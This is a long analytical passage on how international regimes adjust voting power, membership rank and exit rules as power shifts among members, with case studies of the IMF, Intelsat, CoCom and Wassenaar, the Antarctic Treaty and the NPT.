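In the first distribution, the founder holds three of the five decisive positions. In the second there are six, and each of the three members holds two. Losing a fifth of its votes has therefore reduced the founder's power, measured by its share of decisive positions, by almost half.

Suppose three members share 100 votes and a decision needs 51. A founder with 51 votes decides everything alone and has 100 percent of the power. With 50 votes, it has 60 percent, because it needs one partner but nothing can pass without it. With 49, the other two can outvote it together, and its power drops to a third. Its votes could then fall to 34, with the others at 33 each, without reducing its power further.

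Such jumps can undo the advantage of a gradual decline. If control depends on votes, a founder that expects to fall from 50 to 49 would suddenly lose its veto, so it has a strong reason to block the update, demand a new majority rule or leave before that happens. The United States is in a similar position at the IMF, where it would lose its veto if its share of the votes fell by about one and a half percentage points.

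Raising the required majority can postpone the jump. If the votes are 49, 30 and 21 and members raise the threshold from 51 to 52, the founder again has 60 percent of the power. The IMF's move from 80 to 85 percent had a similar effect. But if the threshold rose to 80, nothing could pass unless all three agreed, and each would again have a third of the power.

Having more members makes the first drop smaller. If four equal members share the votes that the founder does not hold, the founder's power falls from 79 to 64 percent when its votes go from 50 to 49. Its power falls again, from 64 to 38 percent, when its votes go from 35 to 34. Members can find these drops before they sign by calculating voting power over the range of votes they expect.

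The index treats every combination of members as equally likely, but real members have allies and rivals. If the second and third members are rivals who never vote together, a founder with 40 votes is as indispensable as one with 50. The index also leaves out threats to leave and the work members do before a vote. The IMF's Executive Board, for example, rarely votes formally and tries to reach consensus. The index does show who could block or pass a decision if talks failed, and members negotiate with that in mind.

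### Choosing a measure and a speed

The five regimes make quite different choices about who can delay an update:

| Regime | What counts | How often | Who decides the result | What it takes to change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMF | GDP, openness, variability and reserves, as a guide | At least every five years | Governors with 85 percent of votes | For the 85 percent threshold, three-fifths of members with 85 percent of votes |
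| EU Council | Population | Every year | The Council, bound by official statistics | Ratification by every member state |
| Coffee agreement (2007) | Exports or imports over four years | Every year | The members' council, bound by a formula | A new agreement or an amendment |
| IEA | Oil consumption | Every year | Governing Board, unanimously | Governing Board, unanimously |
| IAEA Board | Advancement in atomic technology | Every year | The outgoing board | Two-thirds of members |

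Frequent reviews of voting power do little if the members who would lose votes can refuse the result. Whether the body that applies the rule has any choice about the result matters more than how often reviews happen. Members are most likely to give up that choice when the regime is founded, but a founder that expects to decline has reasons to resist even then.

A limit on how fast shares can move may persuade it. In the earlier worked example, the founder could secure benefits worth 6 by breaking the regime before its power fell from 0.7 to 0.5, and the rising member could get 4 by leaving afterwards. Suppose a cap makes the founder's share fall from 0.7 to 0.5 in equal steps, beginning when its power falls:

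| Largest fall per period | Periods to reach 0.5 | Value to the founder before the shift (needs 6) | Value to the rising member after the shift (needs 4) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 1 | 5.20 | 5.00 | The founder leaves |
| 0.02 | 10 | 5.83 | 4.30 | The founder leaves |
| 0.0125 | 16 | 6.08 | 4.02 | Both stay |
| 0.01 | 20 | 6.21 | 3.88 | The rising member leaves |

A cap can therefore save the regime without any side payment, but only within a narrow range. It must be tight enough to compensate the founder and loose enough that the rising member does not do better outside. The example assumes that benefits follow shares smoothly, which is a safer assumption for money than for votes. The IMF wants to avoid "excessive change" but does not define it with a number, so members will have to argue at each review about how much is excessive.

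The cap also has to suit the speed of the shift in power. Sixteen years may be tolerable when economies grow a few percent a year, but if a technological lead can disappear in two years, the rising member would spend most of those sixteen years with a share that reflects an outdated balance of power.

### When members manipulate the measure

When votes depend on a number, members have a reason to change it. Liberia and Panama could rank among the largest shipowning nations simply by offering owners a convenient flag. A coffee exporter could raise its export figure by selling off stocks, but the four-year average limits the gain. Doubling exports for one year would raise the average by only 25 percent, and later exports might fall as the stocks ran out.

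Another protection is to require members with more votes to contribute more. An IMF member that wants a larger quota normally pays a quarter of the increase in the IMF's reserve asset or other members' currencies and the rest in its own currency. A state that exaggerated the size of its economy to gain votes would therefore have to pay more. A state that cares more about its dues than its influence may be tempted to understate its economy instead. When the same figure sets both votes and dues, a member has less to gain from distorting it in either direction.

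Independent statistics help only if outsiders can check them. A government has many reasons to count its population accurately, and a large error would show up in other records. Military and technological capabilities are harder to observe, and a state may want to hide them from rivals even when revealing them would earn it votes. Counting only what inspectors have verified gives states some reason to be open, but it underestimates the capabilities of members that prefer secrecy, which may be the members with the best outside options.

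### Does counting capability reward an arms race?

In a security regime, the most natural measure of power may be the thing that members have agreed to restrain. If three states have 100, 100 and 50 missiles, and votes are proportional to arsenal size, the smallest state has 20 percent of the votes. It could raise its share to 33 percent by building 50 more missiles, which would give the others a reason to respond. If all three doubled their original arsenals, each would have its original share of the votes, and there would be 250 more missiles.

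How much this matters depends on what else drives the build-up, and states seldom acquire major weapons to win committee votes. India has held a designated seat on the IAEA's board since 1957, as the most advanced member in its region. It first tested a nuclear device in 1974, and nothing in its case suggests that the seat encouraged it to build the bomb. But India kept the seat after the test, which shows that the board's criterion takes no account of restraint.

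A fixed date, like the NPT's 1967 cutoff, removes the reward entirely, because no later nuclear test can earn a state privileged status. But it also keeps the same states privileged even if power shifts.

Members could instead base votes on something that accompanies power but that the regime doesn't limit, such as GDP or contributions to a common budget. This avoids rewarding states with votes for arming. It works less well if a state's outside option comes from the restricted capability itself, because the state with the fastest-growing arsenal may have a modest economy and would still consider its votes too few.

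The wheat agreements of the late 1940s gave importing countries as a group 1,000 votes and exporting countries another 1,000. Each group's votes were divided according to how much wheat each country had guaranteed to buy or sell. A country gained votes by taking on a larger obligation, and the council redistributed the votes whenever these guarantees changed. A security regime could likewise give a state votes for capabilities that it places under inspection or agrees to limit, and none for capabilities that it hides or that exceed its permitted level.

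Such a rule would still give more votes to states with more capabilities to limit, so states would keep some incentive to build up before bargaining. The regime could reduce that incentive by counting only capabilities that existed before a recent cut-off date and moving the date forward at long intervals. A state would then have to maintain extra capacity for years before it earned any votes for it, but a rising member would have to wait just as long for votes that matched its power.

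## What happened to Intelsat as the United States lost its dominance?

The United States founded Intelsat, a satellite consortium, in 1964 with a majority of the votes and an American company as manager. It later gave up both but remained a member. From 1973, the members recalculated their votes every March based on their use of the system, so a growing member did not have to wait years for its votes to match its position.

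### An interim agreement on American terms

After the Soviet Union put the first man into space in April 1961, President Kennedy wanted a part of the space race that the United States could win, and it led in communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes two further motives. The government wanted to bring the new service to developing countries to keep them from turning communist, and to stop the telephone company AT&T from building a system that served only rich countries. A 1962 law therefore set up a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build a global system with other countries.

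European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. They negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get, and signed an interim agreement in August 1964 with the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan.

Each member's quota set its votes on the governing committee, its share of the satellites and its contribution to the estimated cost of 200 million dollars. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists quotas of 61.0 percent for the United States, 8.4 for Britain, and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Negotiators based the quotas on expected use, estimated from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. The domestic calls included those to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico, which raised the American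 figure.

New members reduced every existing quota proportionally, but Article XII limited the newcomers' combined quotas to 17 percent. The American share therefore could not fall below 61.0 × 0.83, or 50.6 percent. Forethought gives the starting figure as 60.1 percent, but the share could then have fallen to 49.9 percent.

Fourteen kinds of important decision, including the choice of satellite, budgets and large contracts, required more than a majority. They needed the votes of the largest member plus at least 12.5 more. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 between them, so at first the United States needed some European support. If the committee failed to agree within 60 days, the requirement fell to 8.5 for certain decisions about launches, contracts, budgets and the first global satellites. Canada, Australia and Japan could then supply the additional votes, so the Europeans could not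 block the project indefinitely.

European influence was also likely to shrink as the consortium grew, because newcomers diluted the existing quotas while the 12.5-point requirement stayed fixed. Once newcomers from outside Europe held about 4.4 percent, they and the three allies could provide all 12.5 points without European votes. In practice, according to Forethought, the committee made most decisions unanimously.

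COMSAT managed the system and placed most of the contracts, but the committee had to approve large ones. When bids were comparable, COMSAT was supposed to spread the work among member countries roughly in proportion to their quotas.

In return for these terms, Europe won a promise to renegotiate. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so the Europeans wanted to bargain again once they were stronger, while the American negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. Article IX required the committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months after that report. It also required the new terms to protect members' investments and give all members a chance to help set general policy.

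However, Article XV kept the interim agreement in force until the definitive terms replaced it, so the default if negotiations failed favoured the United States.

The United States used its early control of Intelsat to settle the question it cared about most, which was what kind of satellite to use. AT&T had been developing medium-altitude satellites, which move across the sky and need expensive tracking stations on the ground. The US government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and could serve poorer countries and military deployments with simpler equipment. Intelsat adopted them, launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

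### The definitive agreements

The conference opened in Washington in February 1969 with too many competing proposals to settle in a month. A committee narrowed them down, and a second conference in early 1970 took up a compromise from Japan and Australia. Members agreed on a text in May 1971, and it came into force in February 1973, three years after the target date in the interim agreement.

The United States could have prevented this. The new agreement needed approval from two-thirds of the members, and those members had to hold two-thirds of the quotas. The members other than the United States could never together hold more than 49.4 percent of the quotas.

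But refusing could have driven away members the United States depended on. A satellite call needs a ground station at each end, so the United States could not run a global system unless other governments built stations or let Americans build them. Any member could leave the interim agreement on three months' notice, although it had to pay its share of existing contracts. The United States also had less to gain from keeping control, because the system it wanted was already in orbit.

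The new terms appear in INTELSAT's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) and an accompanying operating agreement:

| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of votes | Quotas fixed at entry and diluted by newcomers | Recent use, recalculated every March |
| American votes | 61.0 percent, and never below 50.6 | No more than 40 percent |
| Important decisions | The largest member plus 12.5 points, or 8.5 for some after 60 days | Two-thirds of the votes from at least four governors, or all governors except three |
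| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat's own staff, after a COMSAT contract that ended in 1979 |
| Separate international systems | The aim was a single global system | Members must consult, but the findings are only recommendations |

The voting rule ended the American veto. A member with 40 percent of the votes could stop a decision from getting a two-thirds majority, but on a board of 20, any 17 governors could pass it however few votes they held. The United States therefore needed three other governors on its side to be certain of blocking a decision. It also could not veto amendments to the main agreement, because 85 percent of the member states could adopt one regardless of their investment shares.

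Management changed hands more gradually. COMSAT went on running the satellites under a six-year contract while the board studied how other organizations managed advanced technology. A director general had to take office by the end of 1976 and supervise COMSAT for the rest of the contract. This gave the new staff time to learn the work before they took full responsibility for it.

### One annual recalculation

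The interim quotas had not changed with use, so a country whose traffic grew quickly relied more and more on satellites that others had paid for. INTELSAT's *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) argued that regular adjustment would keep the gap between ownership and use from widening.

Article 6 of the operating agreement set each member's investment share equal to its percentage of total use. To measure use, Intelsat divided the charges a member owed for the six months before 1 March by the number of days those charges covered. It ignored charges that covered fewer than 90 days. No member's share could fall below 0.05 percent.

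Suppose the consortium has 20 governors, one for the founder, one for a rising member and 18 for everyone else. It has net assets of 300 million dollars, and the six months contain 181 days.

| | Founder | Rising member | The other 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old investment share | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| Charges for six months | $8.326 million | $2.534 million | $7.240 million |
| Charges per day | $46,000 | $14,000 | $40,000 |
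| New investment share | 46% | 14% | 40% |
| Payment for the change | Receives $12 million | Pays $12 million | None |
| New votes | 40% | 14.3% | 45.7% |

The rising member has gained 4 percent of the consortium, so under Article 7 it pays 4 percent of the value of the net assets. The founder has lost the same share and receives the money. The founder's 46 percent share exceeds the limit on votes by six points, and the agreement divides the excess equally among the other 19 governors. The new votes take effect at the next annual meeting of the members' telecommunications bodies.

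The founder in this example already had 40 percent of the votes before the recalculation, because the cap limited it to that level. A fall in its use therefore reduces its votes only once its share drops below 40 percent.

The payment made a loss of votes easier to accept, but it compensated the founder only for its investment. Intelsat valued its assets at their original cost, less depreciation and debts. Members received no compensation for losing influence over where to place satellites or whom to hire.

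As at the IMF, having to pay for a larger share also discouraged members from inflating the figure that set their votes. A member whose use had grown could ask to keep its old share, but only if others agreed to take on the difference. This suggests the negotiators expected some members to see a larger share as a burden.

Use also has a serious weakness as a measure of power. A state that moves its calls onto its own satellites can manage better without the consortium, but it loses votes because it uses the consortium less. Intelsat's formula could keep votes in line with traffic, but it could not satisfy states whose strength came from having an alternative. The freedom to build separate systems mattered more to those states than the formula did.

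### The American share after 1973

Membership grew from 19 countries in 1964 to 109 in 1983, and the American share fell. When GAO (1996), the US Congress's auditing agency, examined the consortium, COMSAT held 19 percent, still the largest single share but less than a third of the original quota. However, Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* reports that the share rose by about two points in one year.

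As in the EU Council, control shifted most when members adopted a new formula. In 1973, they replaced an American majority with a cap of 40 percent. The annual updates then let the American share fall much further without another conference.

Intelsat's main difficulty in later years was competition. Countries began to run domestic satellite systems in the 1970s, and regional ones such as Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab states' Arabsat followed in the 1980s. Growth in Intelsat's full-time circuits for calls and data slowed from about 25 percent in 1980 to 7 percent in 1987. In the 1990s fibre-optic cables took over calls between fixed points, and Intelsat turned to other services and to regions the cables did not reach.

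Intelsat had to charge everyone the same rate for the same type of use, which made competition harder to survive. Suppose half its calls are on busy routes and cost 2 each to carry, while the other half are on quiet routes and cost 6. A uniform price of 4 covers its costs. If a competitor offers the busy routes at 3, Intelsat can match that price everywhere and lose an average of 1 per call, or keep its price, be left with the quiet routes, and lose 2 per call. According to Forethought, competition in rich countries also forced prices down in developing countries, where they would otherwise have been much higher.

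Intelsat also had advantages that its competitors resented. President Clinton's White House economists pointed to its valuable orbital positions, tax privileges and immunity from competition law. They thought the greatest obstacle for potential rivals was probably that governments and national telephone monopolies kept them out of their own markets.

By the late 1990s the United States, which had led Intelsat's founding, wanted a different kind of organization. In 1997 Gleason, an official at the US government's telecommunications agency, pressed for a restructuring that would promote competition. He expected companies to spend about $50 billion on new satellite systems by the end of the century. Katkin's *Communication Breakdown?* recounts that Congress mandated privatization in 2000 and that the process began the next year.

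The United States held about a fifth of the votes, too few to impose privatization on Intelsat. But many of the other owners, which had begun as government telephone agencies, had changed too. A U.S. Senate report found that most of Intelsat now belonged to bodies that were at least partly private or had committed to privatization. The end of the Cold War had also made the United States less interested in using satellite service to win over developing countries.

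### Why did the United States accept a smaller role?

Lipscy (2017) uses Intelsat as a test case in *Renegotiating the World Order*. He argues that a regime adjusts more readily when its members have good alternatives, because they can credibly threaten to leave.

Intelsat's history broadly fits this argument. In 1964 the Europeans had no alternative and accepted an American majority. By 1971 they could expect to have an alternative, and they obtained a cap on American votes and more freedom to build regional systems. The comparison is useful because the regime and most of the states were the same. But most rival systems appeared after the definitive agreements, so the prospect of alternatives must have mattered more in 1971 than their existence.

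The theory explains less well why the United States promised in 1964 to renegotiate. The Europeans could not yet build a rival system, and the United States had decided on an international project before consulting them. It also had the means to go ahead alone, since COMSAT had raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before the interim agreement existed.

Cold War aims explain this better. The United States wanted credit for sharing the technology, and imposing a system on other countries would have earned it much less. These aims also help to explain why it later accepted weaker control, since a permanent American majority would have undercut the message that it was sharing the technology. They do not explain the specific terms of 1973, because the Cold War was under way both when the United States insisted on a majority and when it gave one up.

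The military stakes were low enough for the United States to accept giving up control of the consortium. Armed forces built their own satellites for secret communications, and the 1971 agreement did not apply to separate systems used solely for national security. Rockets were the most sensitive technology because they could also deliver nuclear weapons. The interim agreement required contractors to share inventions from jointly funded work but exempted those related to launchers, so the United States could keep its lead in rockets.

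Use was also easy to measure. Intelsat already billed members for it, so the annual update needed no inspectors or new statistics. This probably prevented many disputes, but it cannot explain the 40 percent cap, which limited a member's votes however much it used the system.

Cold War aims and the prospect of alternatives to Intelsat together seem to explain why the United States agreed to share control. Low military stakes made that choice easier, and simple measurement helped the arrangement last. This one case cannot show how much each factor contributed, because all four favored the same outcome.

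The order of events probably mattered too. In the earlier worked example, a founder could accept a smaller later share if it received enough at the start. During its more than eight years of majority control, the United States chose a type of satellite that later members were unlikely to abandon. A founder that had not yet made its most important decisions would have had a stronger reason to keep its majority.

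### Did Intelsat absorb the shift?

For roughly two decades after 1973, Intelsat did well on most of the test. The United States stayed, other countries kept joining, and control moved from the United States to the other members. The US voting share fell because the rules required it, without a walkout or a threat to end the agreement.

The evidence that Intelsat restrained its members is weaker. A member planning a separate international system had to consult the others and avoid "significant economic harm" to Intelsat, but it could legally ignore their findings. Members had weakened this restraint in the same agreement that redistributed the votes. The weaker rule may have kept states with growing space industries in Intelsat, but it did little to stop them from doing what they wanted.

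Intelsat's demanding obligation to serve all countries at equal rates lasted until privatization. The arrangement failed because cables and private satellites made the shared system less necessary, and redistributing votes could not have prevented that. The members converted the consortium into a company rather than breaking up in a dispute over control. Most of its owners had already gone through privatization at home.

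The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), a treaty body, still exists but has a much smaller role. It protects the orbital positions and frequencies that members regard as their "common heritage", according to ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XII(c)(ii)* (2026). ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025) warns that the organization lacks the money to do its job properly and hopes to get more from SES, the satellite company that now owns Intelsat.

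The power shift was also unusually easy. It took decades, and the states that gained votes were mostly allies or customers of the United States. The Soviet Union, the main US rival, stayed outside and launched its own system, Intersputnik, in 1971, so the members never had to decide how many votes to give it.

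## Who can join, gain standing or leave as power shifts?

A voting formula like Intelsat's applies only to members. A regime also needs rules on who may join, what rank each member holds, and how a member can leave. A shift in power can strain any of these rules, since a rising state may want to join, want a higher rank if it is already a member, or be strong enough to threaten to leave.

### Admitting states in sequence

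A founder can invite every state at the start, or begin with a few committed ones and admit others later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue for the second approach. Reluctant states that join at the start help write the rules and weaken them. If committed states write the rules first and admit others as they become willing to accept them, cooperation can end up deeper than if every state had joined at the start.

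Suppose three of seven states want each member to accept eight inspections a year, and the other four want only four inspections. If all seven found the regime and decide by majority, they will settle on four inspections. If the three strict states found it alone, they can choose eight and require five of seven votes for any later change. The other four states can then join but cannot lower the number by themselves.

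Prospective members will join only if doing so leaves them better off. If membership is worth 10 to each of them, and every inspection beyond the fourth reduces that value by 2, they gain 2 by joining at eight inspections. At ten they would lose 2, so they would stay out.

The same voting rule becomes a problem when power shifts. Suppose one of the later members grows stronger and could now get 3 by leaving, but gets only 2 from a regime with eight inspections. It will leave unless the number of inspections falls to seven, which would give it 4. The four later members would all vote for seven, but they need a fifth vote from a founder. Sequential admission protects the founders' terms from all newcomers, including one that the regime now needs to keep.

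Admission is also when existing members have the most leverage over a rising state. China negotiated for 15 years before it joined the WTO in 2001, and it accepted terms that the founders had never faced. For 12 years, one of these terms let other members restrict surges of Chinese exports under easier conditions than the ordinary safeguard rules required. Once China was a member, changing the WTO's rules required its agreement too.

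This leverage depends on outsiders wanting something that members can withhold, such as access to markets or technology. Members of an arms limitation agreement have much less leverage. When a few states cap their missiles, an outsider benefits without joining, and it may gain most by delaying membership while it builds its own. Sequential admission therefore works best in trade and worst where the state that most needs restraining has the least reason to apply.

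### From CoCom to the Wassenaar Arrangement

In export controls on military technology, a small regime gave way to a wide one. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began work in 1950. Its members were the United States and its allies, 17 states by the end, and it aimed to keep strategic goods from the Soviet bloc and China. A member needed the consent of all the others to sell a listed item to one of these countries, so each member could veto the others' sales.

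Even this small group had trouble enforcing its rules. In the early 1980s a subsidiary of the Japanese company Toshiba secretly sold the Soviet Union machine tools that could make quieter submarine propellers. But members at least agreed on whom they were trying to restrain. When the Soviet Union collapsed, they lost that common purpose, and CoCom closed in March 1994.

Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, started in 1996 with 33 members, including Russia and several of its former allies, and now has 42. It covers conventional arms and "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Members agree on lists of controlled items and exchange information about sales. Unlike CoCom, the arrangement is not directed against any state or group of states, and each government decides for itself whether to license an export. If one member refuses a sale of certain sensitive goods, another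 may still approve it but must notify the rest.

Wider membership brought important suppliers under common lists. States outside the arrangement, such as Israel and Singapore, have also based their own controls on these lists.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a weaker restraint than CoCom was, and its control lists are harder to update. Both bodies required unanimity to change their lists, but CoCom's members broadly shared an adversary, whereas Wassenaar gives a veto to Russia, from which other members now want to withhold technology. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, members struggled to agree on new controls, and several then acted outside the arrangement. In September 2024, for example, the United States restricted exports of quantum computers and advanced chipmaking equipment, and waived licences for countries that had adopted equivalent controls.

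These states had in effect returned to a smaller group while keeping their seats in the larger one. This limits the damage one veto can do, and the old lists stay in force. But it also leaves the larger group to manage technologies that matter less each year. Pax Silica, a newer US-led group for AI supply chains, also began with a limited set of partners.

Wassenaar has wide membership, but it does not include China, the state whose power is growing fastest. Because Wassenaar decides by consensus, admitting China would give it a veto over controls that several members aim at China.

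### Earned rank and fixed rank

A state that joins a regime may still have little say in it. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 both divide their members into ranks, but a newcomer can rise only under the Antarctic Treaty.

The Antarctic Treaty reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and freezes all territorial claims. Its twelve original signatories, among them the United States and the Soviet Union, have permanent "consultative" status, which gives them the right to take part in decisions. Under Article IX, any state that joins later gains the same status for as long as it conducts "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, for example by setting up a station or sending an expedition.

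India and China, two large states that might have led a challenge to the regime, used this route in the 1980s and gained a share in running it. India sent its first expedition in 1981, before joining the treaty, when Malaysia and other developing countries were starting to attack the regime at the UN as a club for rich states. India joined in August 1983 and became a consultative party the next month. China joined the same year and gained consultative status in 1985, after building a station.

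By 2014 the number of consultative parties had grown from the original twelve to 29. The treaty's ban on military activity still applied, and the parties had added a ban on mining in 1991. The regime had absorbed shifts in power better than most, since more states shared control and the central restraints remained in force. This was easier than it looks, though, because nobody could yet profit from Antarctic minerals and no state's survival depended on the continent.

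The criterion is also less automatic than its wording suggests, because the existing consultative parties decide by consensus whether an applicant's research is substantial. At their 2024 meeting in Kochi they could not agree to admit either Canada or Belarus. Each state they admit gets a veto, which makes later decisions harder. In 2022 China alone held up a proposal to give emperor penguins special protection.

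The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes a member as a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Five states qualify, including France and China, even though they did not join until 1992. Every other member has to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections, however powerful it becomes.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty defines nuclear-weapon states as those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1967. India first tested one in 1974, so it can join only if it gives up its weapons or members amend the definition. An amendment needs a majority of all the parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency. India has therefore stayed out, as have Pakistan and Israel.

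| | Antarctic Treaty | NPT |
|---|---|---|
| Basis of the higher rank | Substantial research in Antarctica | A nuclear explosion before 1967 |
| Can a later member gain it? | Yes, if the consultative parties agree | No, without an amendment |
| Can a founder lose it? | No | No |
| What India did | Joined in 1983 and gained a full say within a month | Stayed outside |

Other states eventually accommodated India without changing the treaty. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, which coordinates exports of nuclear technology, was formed in response to India's 1974 test. In 2008, after a campaign by the United States, the group exempted India from its ban on nuclear trade with states that do not accept inspections of all their facilities. India agreed to open its civilian reactors to inspection but kept its military ones closed. India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017, but China has kept it out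 of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

India thus gained some of the benefits of membership without being bound by the NPT's central restraint. The exemption eased a conflict that the fixed date had created, but it also gave other states reason to wonder whether they could build weapons, wait, and get similar treatment.

The NPT had good reason not to let states earn their rank as the Antarctic regime does. Antarctic research is harmless and the regime's members want more of it, but neither is true of nuclear tests. The NPT's fixed date has probably encouraged restraint. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined in 1991 without any special rank, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined on the same terms in 1993 and 1994, after committing to give up the Soviet weapons on their territory. But the NPT lacks a way to give a rising state more influence based on something other than nuclear weapons.

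### How treaties let members leave

Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, found that 60 percent of a random sample of 142 treaties had a clause allowing withdrawal. Helfer, in *Flexibility in International Agreements*, reports that human rights agreements in the sample almost always had one, while more than half of the security agreements did not. Most treaties in the sample have only two parties, and Helfer suspects that exit clauses are more common in agreements among many states.

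Withdrawal clauses usually control when members can leave. A notice period is the time between a member's announcement and its departure, most often six or twelve months. A waiting period is the time after a treaty takes effect during which no member may leave. Koremenos and Nau found longer notice periods where members had strong incentives to cheat, and longer waiting periods where the treaty was meant to solve a commitment problem. This makes sense because notice gives the other members time to prepare before one is freed from its obligations, while a waiting period lets a government commit itself to staying for the first years.

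States often depart from the legal default of twelve months' notice. Huysmans and Crombez (2016) note in *Exit Clauses* that more than half of the agreements in Koremenos's later sample did so.

The Paris Agreement on climate change shows how a temporary bar on withdrawal can delay an exit while a regime is young. It barred withdrawal for three years and then required a year's notice. President Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave, but the exit took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the presidential election. The country rejoined under his successor after 107 days. When Trump returned to office in January 2025, the three-year bar had long expired, and the second withdrawal took one year. Such a bar offers no protection against a power shift that comes decades later.

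Exit clauses are also a concession to weak states, as the founders of the IMF recognized. States that cannot block decisions want to be able to leave. The Loop reports that among the founding treaties of international organizations, 41 percent of those that require unanimity contain an exit clause, compared with 57 percent of those that give each state one vote and decide by majority, and 77 percent of those that weight votes, usually in favour of powerful states.

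### When a member's "supreme interests" are at stake

Arms control treaties often demand a reason for leaving. Under Article X of the NPT, a party may withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain those events. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences, had a similar clause with six months' notice. As Helfer points out, such treaties generally let the departing state judge whether it has met the condition.

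In March 1993, North Korea gave the three months' notice required to withdraw from the NPT, citing American military exercises with South Korea and inspectors' demand for access to two sites they suspected of holding nuclear waste. The notice period became a bargaining deadline. North Korea suspended its withdrawal one day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 it agreed to freeze its reactors in return for fuel oil and a promise of two reactors less suited to making weapons.

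That deal collapsed in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period ten years earlier. The other parties never settled whether the withdrawal was valid. The Security Council imposed no penalty for it, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

A state can use its years inside a regime to build up the means to do without it, which should worry members more than how North Korea counted its notice period. Article X does not require a departing state to return equipment or materials obtained as a member. The three-month notice period also gives other members little time to respond, since the departing state chooses when to give notice and can prepare beforehand.

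The American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty was orderly by comparison. President George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended six months later. The treaty barred defences that the United States said it needed against missiles from states such as North Korea and Iran. The United States and the Soviet Union had been rough equals when they signed it in 1972. By 2001 the Soviet Union was gone, Russia's economy was a small fraction of America's, and the United States had much less to fear from an arms race.

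Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The day after the treaty ended, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned land-based missiles with several warheads. The United States and Russia had already signed another treaty reducing their deployed warheads, so the American withdrawal did not end arms control between them. But in 2018 Putin presented new nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and described them as a response to the withdrawal.

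Neither clause stopped a determined government from leaving, but both required it to announce its departure, and in 1993 that was enough to produce a deal. With the ABM Treaty, the United States, as the stronger party, had no interest in a deal because Russia could offer nothing it valued more than the freedom to build missile defenses.

### Who leaves, and what happens to the regime

Broader data suggest that declining states are more likely to leave than rising ones. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas 2026) counts 387 withdrawals from formal international organizations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. The states that left had often come to want different policies from the other members and were often losing power relative to them.

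Their explanation resembles the logic of preventive exit, in which a declining state has reason to act before its bargaining position gets worse, while a rising state does better by waiting. Populist or nationalist governments were not systematically more likely to withdraw. Withdrawal has also not become more frequent in the data, despite the attention recent cases have received.

By one calculation, governments carry out only about 10 percent of their threats to leave. About half of the states that do leave later return, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas. The United States, for example, has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization, twice and returned twice.

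Withdrawals from treaties are more common than these figures suggest, since many treaties do not create an organization. Helfer counted 1,546 withdrawals from multilateral agreements between 1945 and 2004, but only 191 of the 5,416 agreements lost any member this way.

A regime's survival seems to depend on which members leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, followed 532 organizations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. They counted an organization as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years, or dissolved its headquarters. Neither an average withdrawal nor the departure of several members at once made a clear difference to an organization's chances of survival.

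One estimate implies that the exit of a founding member multiplies an organization's risk of death in the following year by about five, although the data are compatible with anything from about 1.4 to 20. Part of this association may arise because founders leave organizations that are already failing. The Warsaw Pact lost founding members shortly before it dissolved, but the end of the Cold War caused both the exits and the dissolution.

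Losing an economically powerful member had no such effect. Only five of the 51 organizations that lost one eventually died. The statistical model even associates the loss with a lower risk of death, but the estimated risk is implausibly close to zero, which usually means that no organization in the data happened to die in the year after such an exit. A safer conclusion is that organizations often survive the departure of a rich member. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, and none of them died.

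A rich member's exit can also force reform. When the United States left the UN's industrial development agency in 1996, the agency lost a quarter of its budget and restructured. The United States did not come back, but Britain and Germany stayed because of the reforms. In 1991 Australia, which mined 30 percent of the world's bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium, announced that it would leave the International Bauxite Association, a group of producer countries. The association later dissolved. The remaining members of a regime can replace a departing member's money more easily than its control over what the regime exists to manage.

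The study has two limits that matter for a regime with a declining founder. It estimates the effects of losing a founder and of losing a rich member separately, so it does not show what happens when the departing state is both. It also measures whether organizations survive, which they can do without restraining any of their members.

### Leaving as a way to bargain

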